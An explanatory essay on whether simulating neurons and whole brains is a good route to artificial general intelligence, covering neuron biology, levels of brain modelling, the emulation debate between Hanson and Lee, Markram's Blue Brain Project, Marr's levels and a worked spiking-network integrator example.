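# Simulating neurons as a route to artificial general intelligence, and the higher-level abstractions that could replace it

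## Neurons, brain models and levels of description

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and perform the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Because human brains already have that range, one proposed way to build AGI is to copy the brain in software by simulating its cells and the connections between them. Neuroscientists build such simulations mainly to study how nervous systems work, and critics of the AGI proposal usually accept that use. They object that copying cells is an inefficient way to build AGI, because a machine might have the brain's abilities without its biology. The dispute is largely about how much biological detail intelligence depends on.

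### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals to other nerve cells, muscles or glands. *Neurons and Glia* (Kelly, 2022) describes its main parts. The cell body, or soma, holds the nucleus. Dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons. The axon is a fibre that carries the neuron's own signal away, over a fraction of a centimetre in some cells and more than a metre in others. A synapse is the junction where an axon passes its signal to another cell. At most synapses in vertebrate brains, a tiny gap separates the two cells. The sending cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap, and receptors on the receiving cell detect them.

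The signal depends on ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that let only certain electrically charged atoms through. The inside of a resting neuron in a mammal sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside (Kelly, 2022, *Firing Messages*). Incoming signals open channels in the dendrites and push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, another set of channels opens and triggers a spike, the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal to one another.

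*Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes a spike as a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. A single incoming spike typically moves the receiving cell's voltage by about 1 millivolt, and the threshold lies 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, so a neuron needs roughly 20 to 50 incoming spikes close together before it fires. All the spikes from one neuron look alike, so their shape carries no information, and only their number and timing matter. Many simplified models therefore replace the whole pulse with an event at a single point in time.

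The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the true number, since estimates run from 61 to 99 billion and the data are too limited to justify choosing one figure.

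Researchers calculate the total number of synapses in the brain from the number of connections per neuron, which *Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing* puts at up to about 10,000. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves the product because each synapse belongs to two cells. With 86 billion neurons, this gives 430 trillion synapses if each neuron has 10,000, and a little over 100 trillion if the average is 2,500. An estimate can't be much more precise than on the order of 100 trillion or more.

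Synapses can also strengthen, weaken, form or disappear. Neuroscientists call these lasting changes plasticity and think they underlie learning. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains in software, remarks that a brain model without plasticity would resemble a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually down to single synapses. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, slice it very thin, image the slices (generally with an electron microscope) and trace each cell from slice to slice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that complete connectomes exist only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, whose brain has some 140,000 neurons. In the mouse, the largest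 densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Electron microscopy leaves out most of the molecular information that determines how strongly a synapse acts, so researchers have to add rules for what each cell and synapse does before they can run a connectome as a working model.

### A ladder of models

Those rules can include almost any amount of biology. The lowest-level models track chemical reactions between molecules inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a count of about 200 chemical species involved in synaptic plasticity alone.

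Compartment models, the next level up, divide a neuron into many small connected segments, each with its own voltage. The modeller treats each segment as an electrical circuit in which the membrane is a capacitor and the ion channels are variable resistors. A computer solves the circuit equations in time steps of a small fraction of a millisecond. Modellers commonly make the segments short enough that neighbouring voltages differ by only about 5%, which can mean segments of 10 micrometres or less in a heavily branched neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model detailed enough to resolve synapses needs on the order of 10,000 compartments per neuron. Biophysical simulation is the general name for computing neurons' voltages and ion currents in this way.

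A point neuron represents a whole cell as a single unit with one voltage. In the best-known version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, inputs push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets it. Point neurons leave out dendrites, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) argues that this omission matters because the main excitatory cells of the cortex process inputs locally along their dendrites before the signals reach the cell body.

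Rate units also leave out the spikes and carry only an average level of activity. They come from Wilson and Cowan's equations for whole populations of neurons. *Stable Synchronous Propagation in Feedforward Networks for Biped Locomotion* (2025) uses a version that describes each neuron with two numbers, its activity and a fatigue variable that makes the activity die down again. Most artificial neural networks simplify further. Each unit passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed function. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* notes that this simplification makes large-scale learning tractable.

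The most abstract models are whole-function models, which describe what a brain region or an ability does with information without representing neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom sort this into eleven levels, adapting a scheme John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Six of the levels matter most here.

| Level | Name in the roadmap | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and operations on it, without cells |
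| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons (rate units) |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes and changing synapses (point neurons) |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages (compartment models) |
| 6 | Metabolome | The same, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |

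The levels are numbered from the most abstract, so a "low-level" model in the ordinary sense has a high number. The computing power required rises steeply towards level 11, where the model includes quantum interactions, but the modeller needs to understand less. Basic mechanics is well understood, whereas hardly anyone could write down what a given area of cortex computes. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed models need enormous quantities of simple facts, such as where the molecules are, while abstract models need fewer but very complicated ones.

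In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that copying a brain would take a model at levels 4 to 6. Two participants had more hope for abstract models, and two thought that early attempts might have to go down to level 8 or 9. The participants had come to discuss brain emulation, and the poll concerned what would reproduce a brain, which may be more than intelligence requires. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary among the field's central unsolved problems.

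There may be no single right level of description. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), scientists look for the coarsest model that is still causally valid for what they want to predict. Someone studying a drug that blocks one type of ion channel needs a model that includes ion channels, but someone studying how a network stores a memory may not.

### Simulation, emulation and functional equivalence

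The 2008 roadmap distinguishes simulation from emulation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some chosen level of description. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by mimicking its processor and memory. The emulator does not model the old chips' electronics, because doing so would be slow and add little of use.

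A footnote in the roadmap makes the distinction formal. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes by a rule f that takes in the current input I, and suppose a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs from nearly the same starting state. The simulation is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f once the states are matched one to one.

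Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) adopt this framework and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may closely imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. They treat accuracy separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

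Neuroscientists do not ordinarily follow these definitions. A "biophysical simulation" of cortex is meant to reproduce its internal dynamics, so under the roadmap's definitions it is an attempt at a partial emulation.

Under the outward half of the definition alone, two systems are functionally equivalent if, for every input u in a stated set U, their outputs differ by no more than a stated tolerance ε at every time t. A claim of equivalence has little meaning unless it specifies both U and ε. The diary model might meet the tolerance on the topics that the diary covers and fail on everything else. For a model of one neuron, ε might be a millisecond in the timing of each spike, and U might be the inputs that the cell receives in a living animal.

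A model is unlikely to match a brain's activity exactly over long periods. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. They suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. A run of the model would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

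### Scale separation

Whether a modeller can leave out small parts without spoiling the result depends on scale separation, the condition under which one can predict large-scale behaviour without tracking small-scale detail. Logic operations in a computer have it. The currents in the transistors vary a little from moment to moment, but a program that tracks only ones and zeros reproduces everything that the machine computes. A laser has it too: equations for the growth and decay of its modes of light work without an equation for every atom. Turbulent fluid is the roadmap's example of a system without it, because one cannot predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scale as well. (Engineers do estimate averages, such as the drag on a wing, with approximate models, so the failure concerns the detailed course of the flow.)

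Nobody has shown whether the brain has a cut-off, meaning a level below which simpler rules can replace the finer detail. Experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so very small events can sometimes change behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom make the existence of a cut-off a key assumption of brain emulation but leave open whether the human brain has one. They suggest it might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, and consider a cut-off at the level of small columns of cortical cells less likely. They say brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off anywhere between atoms and the whole brain. Advocates of simulation therefore need this scale separation as much as their critics do, but the two groups disagree about how high the cut-off lies.

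The level of detail required also depends on what the model has to preserve. The roadmap distinguishes an emulation of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills, from a "species generic" emulation with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn. AGI requires at most the second, so evidence that some molecule is essential for preserving one person's memories would not show that it is necessary for intelligence.

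### Marr's three levels

The eleven levels differ in how finely they divide the brain. David Marr, who studied vision, proposed a different set of levels, based on the kind of question being asked. Marr (1982) explains them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

A description at the computational level states what a device computes and why. A cash register adds because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation for the machine.

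The next level is the procedure, which consists of a way of writing the numbers and a method for working on them. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. Binary numerals would need different steps. Roman numerals would make addition harder and multiplication much harder.

The last level is the physical form that carries out the procedure, which could be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. A mechanical register and an electronic one are functionally equivalent with zero tolerance, because they show exactly the same total for every bill that both can display. Someone building a new cash register would therefore not start by copying the gears of an old one.

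Marr describes the three levels as only loosely coupled, but hardware still affects which algorithms are practical. A brain has something like 10,000 connections per cell, whereas the computers of Marr's time had about as many connections as logic gates, so an algorithm that suits one may run badly on the other. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) examines how the practical limits of neurons narrow the choice of algorithm.

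Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that Marr's levels are levels of analysis rather than levels of size, so all three apply to the same mechanism. Their example is a small network in the brainstem that helps to aim the eyes. It receives signals for how fast the eye should move and produces signals for where the eye should point. This is mathematical integration, because position is the integral of velocity. Someone could record every ion current in those cells without noticing that they integrate, even though the currents explain how they do it.

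### The question and four answers to it

The question here is whether simulating cells is a good way to build general intelligence. If brain activity is computable and a usable cut-off exists, a detailed enough simulation should work in principle, but it might still take far more computing, data or time than some other method. Whether simulation helps neuroscience is a separate question, because neuroscientists often study the biological detail itself.

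One view is that researchers should simulate the brain in detail, because a faithful copy would reproduce intelligence even if nobody understood how it arises. A second is that they should work out what functions the brain performs and build those without simulating its cells. A third is that they should assemble intelligence from designed modules, each with a defined function and interface. A fourth is that they should specify a general learning system and let it learn the abstractions through extensive training.

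## The case for simulating the brain in detail

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, which shows that such systems are possible. Advocates of simulation therefore call it an existence proof. They add that if a computer can calculate what a brain does, an accurate enough simulation should be intelligent too, even if no one has a theory of intelligence.

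Jianfeng Feng, who works on a simulation of the whole human brain at Fudan University in Shanghai, defends this route in *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI* (2023). Feng notes that intelligence has no agreed definition. Stephen Hawking's, the ability to adapt to change, would arguably include a chameleon. Feng therefore uses the human brain as the standard, since it is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts. By that standard, Feng argues, deep neural networks copy only the visual pathway that recognises objects and leave out most of the rest of the brain, including emotion. Language may also need the rest, because one laboratory found that the brain's map of word meanings spreads across the whole brain.

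This last step is weaker than the first. Word meanings are spread across the human brain, but a machine might handle language differently. Feng was also writing about the ChatGPT of 2023.

Sandberg and Bostrom think a working example also gives researchers a clear target. In 2008 they thought brain emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. An emulation project can compare each copy with its original. Their milestones run from very small nervous systems through insects and mice to humans. As a test along the way, they suggest training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the emulation remembers the training.

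### A parts list and local rules

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that emulating the brain doesn't require understanding it as a whole. The modeller needs a database of the brain's parts, their properties and their connections, and local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, given its current state and the signals reaching it. A computer applies these rules to every part, advances the simulation by a fraction of a millisecond, and repeats. Together, the local rules make up the rule f for the entire brain, so nobody has to write f down directly.

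The roadmap distinguishes knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose synchronised oscillations help the brain bind the features of an object into one concept. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct simulation will produce them even if the programmer does not know about them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers might complete the parts list and still have no idea how the parts produce intelligence.

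Researchers need some theory to emulate a brain, because they have to decide which data to collect. They also have to know something about the brain's higher functions to test whether the emulation has them.

The update rules may be harder to get than the phrase "parts list" suggests. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, separates scanning a particular brain from working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. The rules for passing signals over milliseconds and seconds are probably tractable, according to the memo, because they rest on well-established biophysics. The rules for learning over hours and days are much less certain. The imaging methods that resolve single synapses destroy the tissue, so experimenters cannot use them to follow the same synapse as it changes. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure the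 results. The memo estimates that this would cost roughly $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, but nobody knows how many would be needed.

Most existing demonstrations keep the synapses fixed, so they don't need learning rules. According to the memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but no longer. AGI has to learn, so a simulation meant to achieve it needs those rules.

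### Running old software on a new machine

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers would reach the processing power of a brain well before anyone could write an equally intelligent program. Engineers could instead emulate a brain, copying the program that evolution had already produced.

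Researchers would first identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and learn how each kind changes in response to its inputs. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the resulting model. Hanson compared this to porting software, or adapting a program to run on a different kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it was written in.

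Hanson later made the comparison more exact in an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants to use an old program on a new computer can watch it run, guess how it works and write a replacement, or they can write an emulator of the old computer and run the program unchanged. In a brain, the cells correspond to the old computer. An engineer has to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why billions of them together can think. Hanson said that emulating a brain would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans and a model of every type of brain cell, and he expected all three within roughly a century.

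Brain emulation has more practical appeal the longer AI would take by other means. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, Hanson estimated that AI would take two to four centuries at the past rate of progress. On that estimate, emulation would probably come first. AI has since advanced far faster, which removes much of the reason to prefer emulation, although emulation might still work.

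The writer Timothy B. Lee (2011) objected to comparing brain simulation with computer emulation. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, he argues that emulators work only because people design computers to a specification, which sets out what an emulator must reproduce and what it can leave out. Brains have no specification, so a modeller has to guess which details matter. Lee expects small errors to grow until the model fails, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

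Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution did design brains in the relevant sense, because it selected them to process signals. Any signal processor contains far more physical detail than signal, and it works only if the irrelevant detail has little effect on the signals. The weather does not have to meet this requirement, because it was not selected to process signals. Hanson points out that people can still think after a blow to the head and can do most jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. An emulation as capable as a person on mild doses of such drugs would be good enough for most work, so it could still be useful with small errors.

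Hanson also cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, answered that nobody had made those ears by scanning a natural one. Engineers knew that an ear turns sound into electrical signals, and they built a different device to do the same. Lee is right about this example, and it favours copying functions over copying cells. Hanson's more general point about signals still holds, but it also supports the critics of detailed simulation. If most of a neuron's physical detail has no effect on its signals, a model that computes every ion current does a lot of unnecessary computation. Hanson asks only for a signal-processing model of each cell type, which could be much simpler.

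Lee's other example was protein folding. In 2011 biologists knew the components of proteins and most of the relevant chemistry, but they could not generally compute a protein's final shape. Lee doubted that computers would do so within a lifetime. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes with close to experimental accuracy. Lee was too pessimistic, but AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were already known instead of simulating the physics of folding step by step, so its success gives little support to detailed simulation.

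The evidence from drugs is mixed too. The 2026 memo also describes moment-to-moment thinking as robust, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. Learning seems more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally at first and then drift over weeks.

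### Markram's scientific case

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, instead wants detail in order to find out how the brain works. Markram (2006) set out the plan for the Blue Brain Project, which his institute and IBM launched in July 2005 to simulate mammalian brains with high biological accuracy. One aim was to study how biological intelligence emerges.

Markram objects to simplified networks because "there are always many ways to engineer a function". A network of point neurons might detect edges in an image, as the visual cortex does, but that would not show that the cortex uses the same method. A neuroscientist needs biological detail to work out which method the cortex uses. The same fact is encouraging for someone building AGI, because it suggests that a machine could have the brain's abilities without its mechanisms.

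The project's first target was a column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres high, with some 10,000 neurons. Markram's laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of cortical neurons and their connections. The plan was to classify the cells by shape and electrical behaviour, then generate as many varied copies of each class as the column needed. Software would add model ion channels to each copy and adjust them until it responded to current like the living cell. The modellers would then connect the cells using measured statistics, such as which types contact which and on what part of the dendrites. They would correct the model by comparing it with further experiments. They would not program the column to perform any task, so any recognisable behaviour would have emerged from the parts.

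This approach had precedents. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the currents through a nerve cell's membrane and showed that just two types of ion channel can produce a spike. Markram also recalls Wilfrid Rall, who worked out how signals spread through branching dendrites while other researchers fiercely resisted the idea that such complexity mattered. Rall's theory later became fundamental to the study of how neurons combine their inputs.

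Fan and Markram (2019) state the principle more strongly in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, calling for a digital copy of the brain rather than an "arbitrary model" that imitates some of its functions. They argue that researchers must simulate every kind of interaction, from genes and proteins to whole brain regions, because no scientific evidence shows that any kind can be ignored. Experimenters will never measure everything, so modellers have to fill the gaps with general principles, such as rules for how cells form connections. Fan and Markram see this as a strength, since experimenters could use a correct principle to work out what they can predict and what they still have to measure.

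The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. A detail may be unnecessary even if nobody has proved that it is, and Markram's own first model worked at the level of cells and left out genes and most molecules. It is also hard to tell when the right function has emerged. The 2021 article *How Blue is the Sky?* warns that lifelike patterns of activity in a simulated circuit do not show that the circuit reproduces meaningful functional states. Two circuits can have similar waves of activity while only one processes information usefully.

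### What the argument assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted their proposal to be open to refutation, so they followed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Their proposal depends mostly on four of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What it claims | What would refute it |
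|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate brain activity, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour | A process in the brain that affects behaviour and that no computer can calculate |
| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything finer | Proof that finer detail changes the brain's behaviour at every such level |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately | Essential parts that nobody can model accurately, even with plenty of data |
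| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could actually build can run the model | A required level of detail that is beyond any practical computer |

The roadmap also assumes that a model needs the brain and only some parts of the body. That assumption would be wrong if normal behaviour depended on fine detail throughout the body.

Of the four, computability is the least disputed among people who treat the brain as an ordinary physical system. It is also the least informative for engineering, because a computable process can still take impractically long to compute.

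Scale separation is harder to test than the table suggests. The roadmap proposes building models of small neural systems at several levels of detail and comparing each with the original. A success would show that the chosen level is detailed enough for that system, but a failure would rule out only that one model, and an advocate could always try again with more detail. But each finer level makes the other two assumptions harder to meet, because there are more kinds of parts to understand and more calculations to run, so repeated failures would make emulation impractical long before anyone proved it impossible.

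### Present aims and timing

Most of the reasons researchers now give for brain emulation have little to do with AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues hope it will provide insight into perception, memory and decision-making, and a faster way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a digital brain would allow countless virtual experiments on diseases such as Alzheimer's and could speed up the search for new drugs. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, emulation is attractive because it would be as easy to manipulate as a computer model and as realistic as a living neural system. The Allen Institute also mentions AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy, but engineers would need to extract principles from the brain to build it, and they might not have to run a whole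 brain to do that.

The argument most relevant to AGI is about safety. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people expect emulation to lead to AI with an architecture like our own, which might be easier to align with human values. This hope is reasonable for a complete and faithful emulation of a decent person, which would presumably keep that person's values, but much less clearly so for a partial copy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project is far more likely to stop before achieving one, having revealed how to make AI more capable without producing a trustworthy mind.

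Emulation might also come too late to affect how AGI turns out. The 2026 memo quotes an estimate by Max Schons, who co-led the 2025 report. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

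AGI could speed up the work, but the memo argues that much of the delay is physical. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. A team would then have to test the whole process on mice before it prepared, sliced and scanned a human brain, and each of those stages would take months. Running the emulation would cost an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than human labour or other AI. The memo also argues that an emulated person would probably be no more trustworthy than an AI system.

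These dates are guesses, and heavy investment could bring them forward. They still count against emulation as a first route to AGI, since the memo's estimates would have to be badly wrong for emulation to come first. The scientific and medical aims of emulation do not depend on whether it reaches AGI first.

### Whether copying is the cheapest way

The brain's existence shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that copying the brain is the most efficient way to build it. A critic can accept everything said so far about the brain and still look for a more efficient way.

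Defenders of detailed simulation argue that nobody yet knows which details can safely be left out. Designers of computer emulators can skip the electronics because they know from the specification that only the logic matters. No one has such a specification for the brain, so a shortcut might remove something that intelligence depends on. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones. Once a detailed model worked, researchers could look for the right abstractions by removing one mechanism at a time and seeing which abilities survived.

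This argument is a good reply to anyone who proposes a simplified copy of the brain. It is weaker against someone who builds a different kind of machine, because that person doesn't need to know which parts of the brain are dispensable and can test the machine for missing abilities.

The same ignorance is also a risk for people trying to simulate the brain. The memo warns that a team could destroy a human brain by scanning it, and only then discover that the scan had missed an important molecule. Zanichelli and colleagues want to reduce that risk by starting with the roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. They propose recording wiring, activity and molecular make-up in the same individual animals, so that researchers can test which details a faithful model needs before anyone pays to do the same with a mammal.

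## The case for copying functions instead of cells

### Feathers and flight

Instead of simulating cells, a builder can work out what the brain computes, find a procedure that computes it, and run that procedure on ordinary hardware. The best-known argument for this approach comes from *Vision*, where Marr writes that nobody could understand perception by studying only neurons and synapses, just as nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. The structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who knows from aerodynamics how a wing produces lift.

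Marr believed that vision researchers had already made this mistake, first with stereopsis (the sense of depth that comes from having two eyes) and then with the perception of surfaces. They became so absorbed in possible mechanisms that they thought they could already build machines to perform these tasks. In Marr's account, real progress on surfaces began when researchers stated exactly what the visual system has to produce. Marr proposed that it produces a "2½-D sketch", a description of how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces.

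Marr used the comparison with bird flight to discuss how to explain the brain. Engineers can extend it to building intelligence, since aeroplanes fly without feathers, but they would need a theory like aerodynamics, which applies to wings of any material. No theory of intelligence is that general, so engineers have no sure way of telling which features of the brain are essential to intelligence and which they can leave out.

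### Which levels matter to a builder

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) apply Marr's levels to AI in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. Like the advocates of simulation, they treat the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. They add that it can guide the search for a general AI, because the number of possible designs is vast and probably very few of them work. They conclude that engineers should study Marr's top two levels and that the physical mechanism is less relevant, and they cite Markram's Blue Brain Project as an example of a different approach. They treat biological plausibility as a guide that engineers can ignore whenever something else works better.

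Experience replay is an example of copying a function instead of cells. According to a prominent theory of memory, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, and the cortex learns from them more slowly. DeepMind used this idea in its deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Consecutive moments in a game are similar, so training on them as they happen can destabilise a network's learning. The deep Q-network therefore stored some of its past experiences and trained on them again later. This required a memory store and a rule for reusing its contents, but not a model of hippocampal cells.

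Attention is another example. Most image-recognition networks used to give every pixel equal priority at the first stage, whereas primates look at one part of a scene after another. Engineers built networks that take a glimpse of part of an image, update an internal state and choose where to look next. These networks could ignore irrelevant objects, and the computation they needed grew more slowly with the size of the image.

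Some of the other examples fit Marr's top two levels less well because they have counterparts in cells and synapses. Dropout, a training method that uses only a random subset of a network's units for each example, was partly inspired by the randomness with which neurons fire. Elastic weight consolidation makes a network's most important connections harder to change when it learns a new task, and Hassabis and colleagues compare it to the way synapses become more stable after learning. Cell biology can therefore help engineers even if they don't simulate cells. Hassabis and colleagues think AI researchers often borrowed from neuroscience without acknowledging it, which makes it hard to say how useful cell biology has been.

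*How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* takes a more biological view, citing many studies in which more brain-like models also performed better. It suggests comparing each layer of a model with brain activity and working hardest on the layers that match poorly. However, training a network to perform well might also make its activity more brain-like, which would explain the same correlation. Even if brain-like activity improves performance, a network can have it without simulating ion channels. *Levels of biological plausibility* rejects the idea that any one level is the true biology, and recommends settling such disputes by comparing how well rival models perform. By that standard, including ion channels is an advantage only if it improves the model.

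### Simple functions with complicated mechanisms

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that nobody will ever understand, and that this hardly matters for AGI.

The first half of the argument relies on a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to configure a reprogrammable chip. The resulting circuit had 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for its task. It used some transistors as something other than on/off switches, took advantage of stray electrical coupling, and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many physical properties besides their main response to inputs, and Byrnes expects evolution to have exploited those properties in a similar way.

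The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters, illustrates how a circuit's function can be much simpler than its mechanism. Researchers have its connectome and have studied it for decades, but according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, they still cannot fully explain how it works. The ganglion produces a rhythm, and Byrnes remarks that a programmer can write one in a single line of code.

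Byrnes generalises from this case, arguing that a brain circuit is useful because it helps an animal exploit some regularity in its surroundings. People should be able to describe that regularity, so they should also be able to describe the useful part of what the circuit does and write their own code for it. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning, predicting and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, because an instinct might have helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, leaving no tidy account of its function.

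Byrnes therefore reaches the odd conclusion that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident or might help the worm in a situation that arises once in five generations, and researchers would have to find out which to understand the whole system. Human intelligence is a specific set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, so researchers trying to build it know what to aim for.

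The rhythm is a favourable example, though, because anyone who can name it can also program it. People can also name conversation, but a programmer can't work out from the name how to produce it. Byrnes gives a good reason to think that every useful ability can be described above the level of cells, but a weaker reason to think that the description is short or easy to find. He calls his optimism a gut feeling and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries.

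Byrnes also suggests, in a reply to a comment, that the algorithms behind human intelligence may be badly suited to spiking neurons. Evolution might have adapted them to neurons anyway because nothing else was available. If so, a simulation of the cells would use much of its computing power to reproduce a workaround.

### The eye-position circuit in neurons and in code

Bechtel and Shagrir's brainstem circuit, which integrates eye velocity to give eye position, is small enough to build both ways. After a movement ends, the eye muscles still need a steady signal, or the eyes will slide back towards the centre, so the circuit also has to hold its total. Let x be the position of the eyes, from −1 at the far left to +1 at the far right, and let u be their velocity. The circuit has to obey the equation

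dx/dt = u

Eliasmith's Neural Engineering Framework turns an equation like this into a network of spiking neurons. *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* describes the framework as part of a tool set for testing ideas about the brain and for building systems that compute chosen functions with neuron-like parts. The tool set also includes the software package Nengo and a theory of how the brain organises information.

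The first step is encoding, which specifies how each neuron responds to x. Neuron i receives the current

J_i = g_i·e_i·x + b_i

where e_i is +1 for a cell that fires faster as the eyes turn right and −1 for one that prefers the left. The gain g_i sets how strongly the cell responds, and b_i is a constant background current. A leaky integrate-and-fire model turns the current into spikes at an average rate a_i(x). Because the gains and background currents differ, each cell has its own curve of firing rate against eye position.

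The second step is decoding. One cell's firing rate is a poor guide to eye position, but a weighted sum over the whole population can be a good one:

x̂ = Σ d_i·a_i(x)

The modeller uses ordinary linear regression to choose the weights d_i that minimise the average squared difference between x and x̂, with some allowance for noise.

The third step makes the population remember. Each spike produces a synaptic current that fades away with a time constant τ, here taken to be 100 milliseconds. Without help, the stored position would fade just as fast. The decoded position therefore has to return to the same neurons as an input, along with the velocity signal multiplied by τ. The synapses then make x follow

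τ·dx/dt = −x + x̂ + τ·u

If x̂ equals x, the first two terms on the right cancel and leave dx/dt = u, as required. To build this feedback into the wiring, the modeller combines decoding and encoding in a single weight for the connection from neuron j to neuron i:

w_ij = g_i·e_i·d_j

A programmer who knows that the circuit integrates can replace the whole network with one line, repeated at every time step dt:

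x ← x + u·dt

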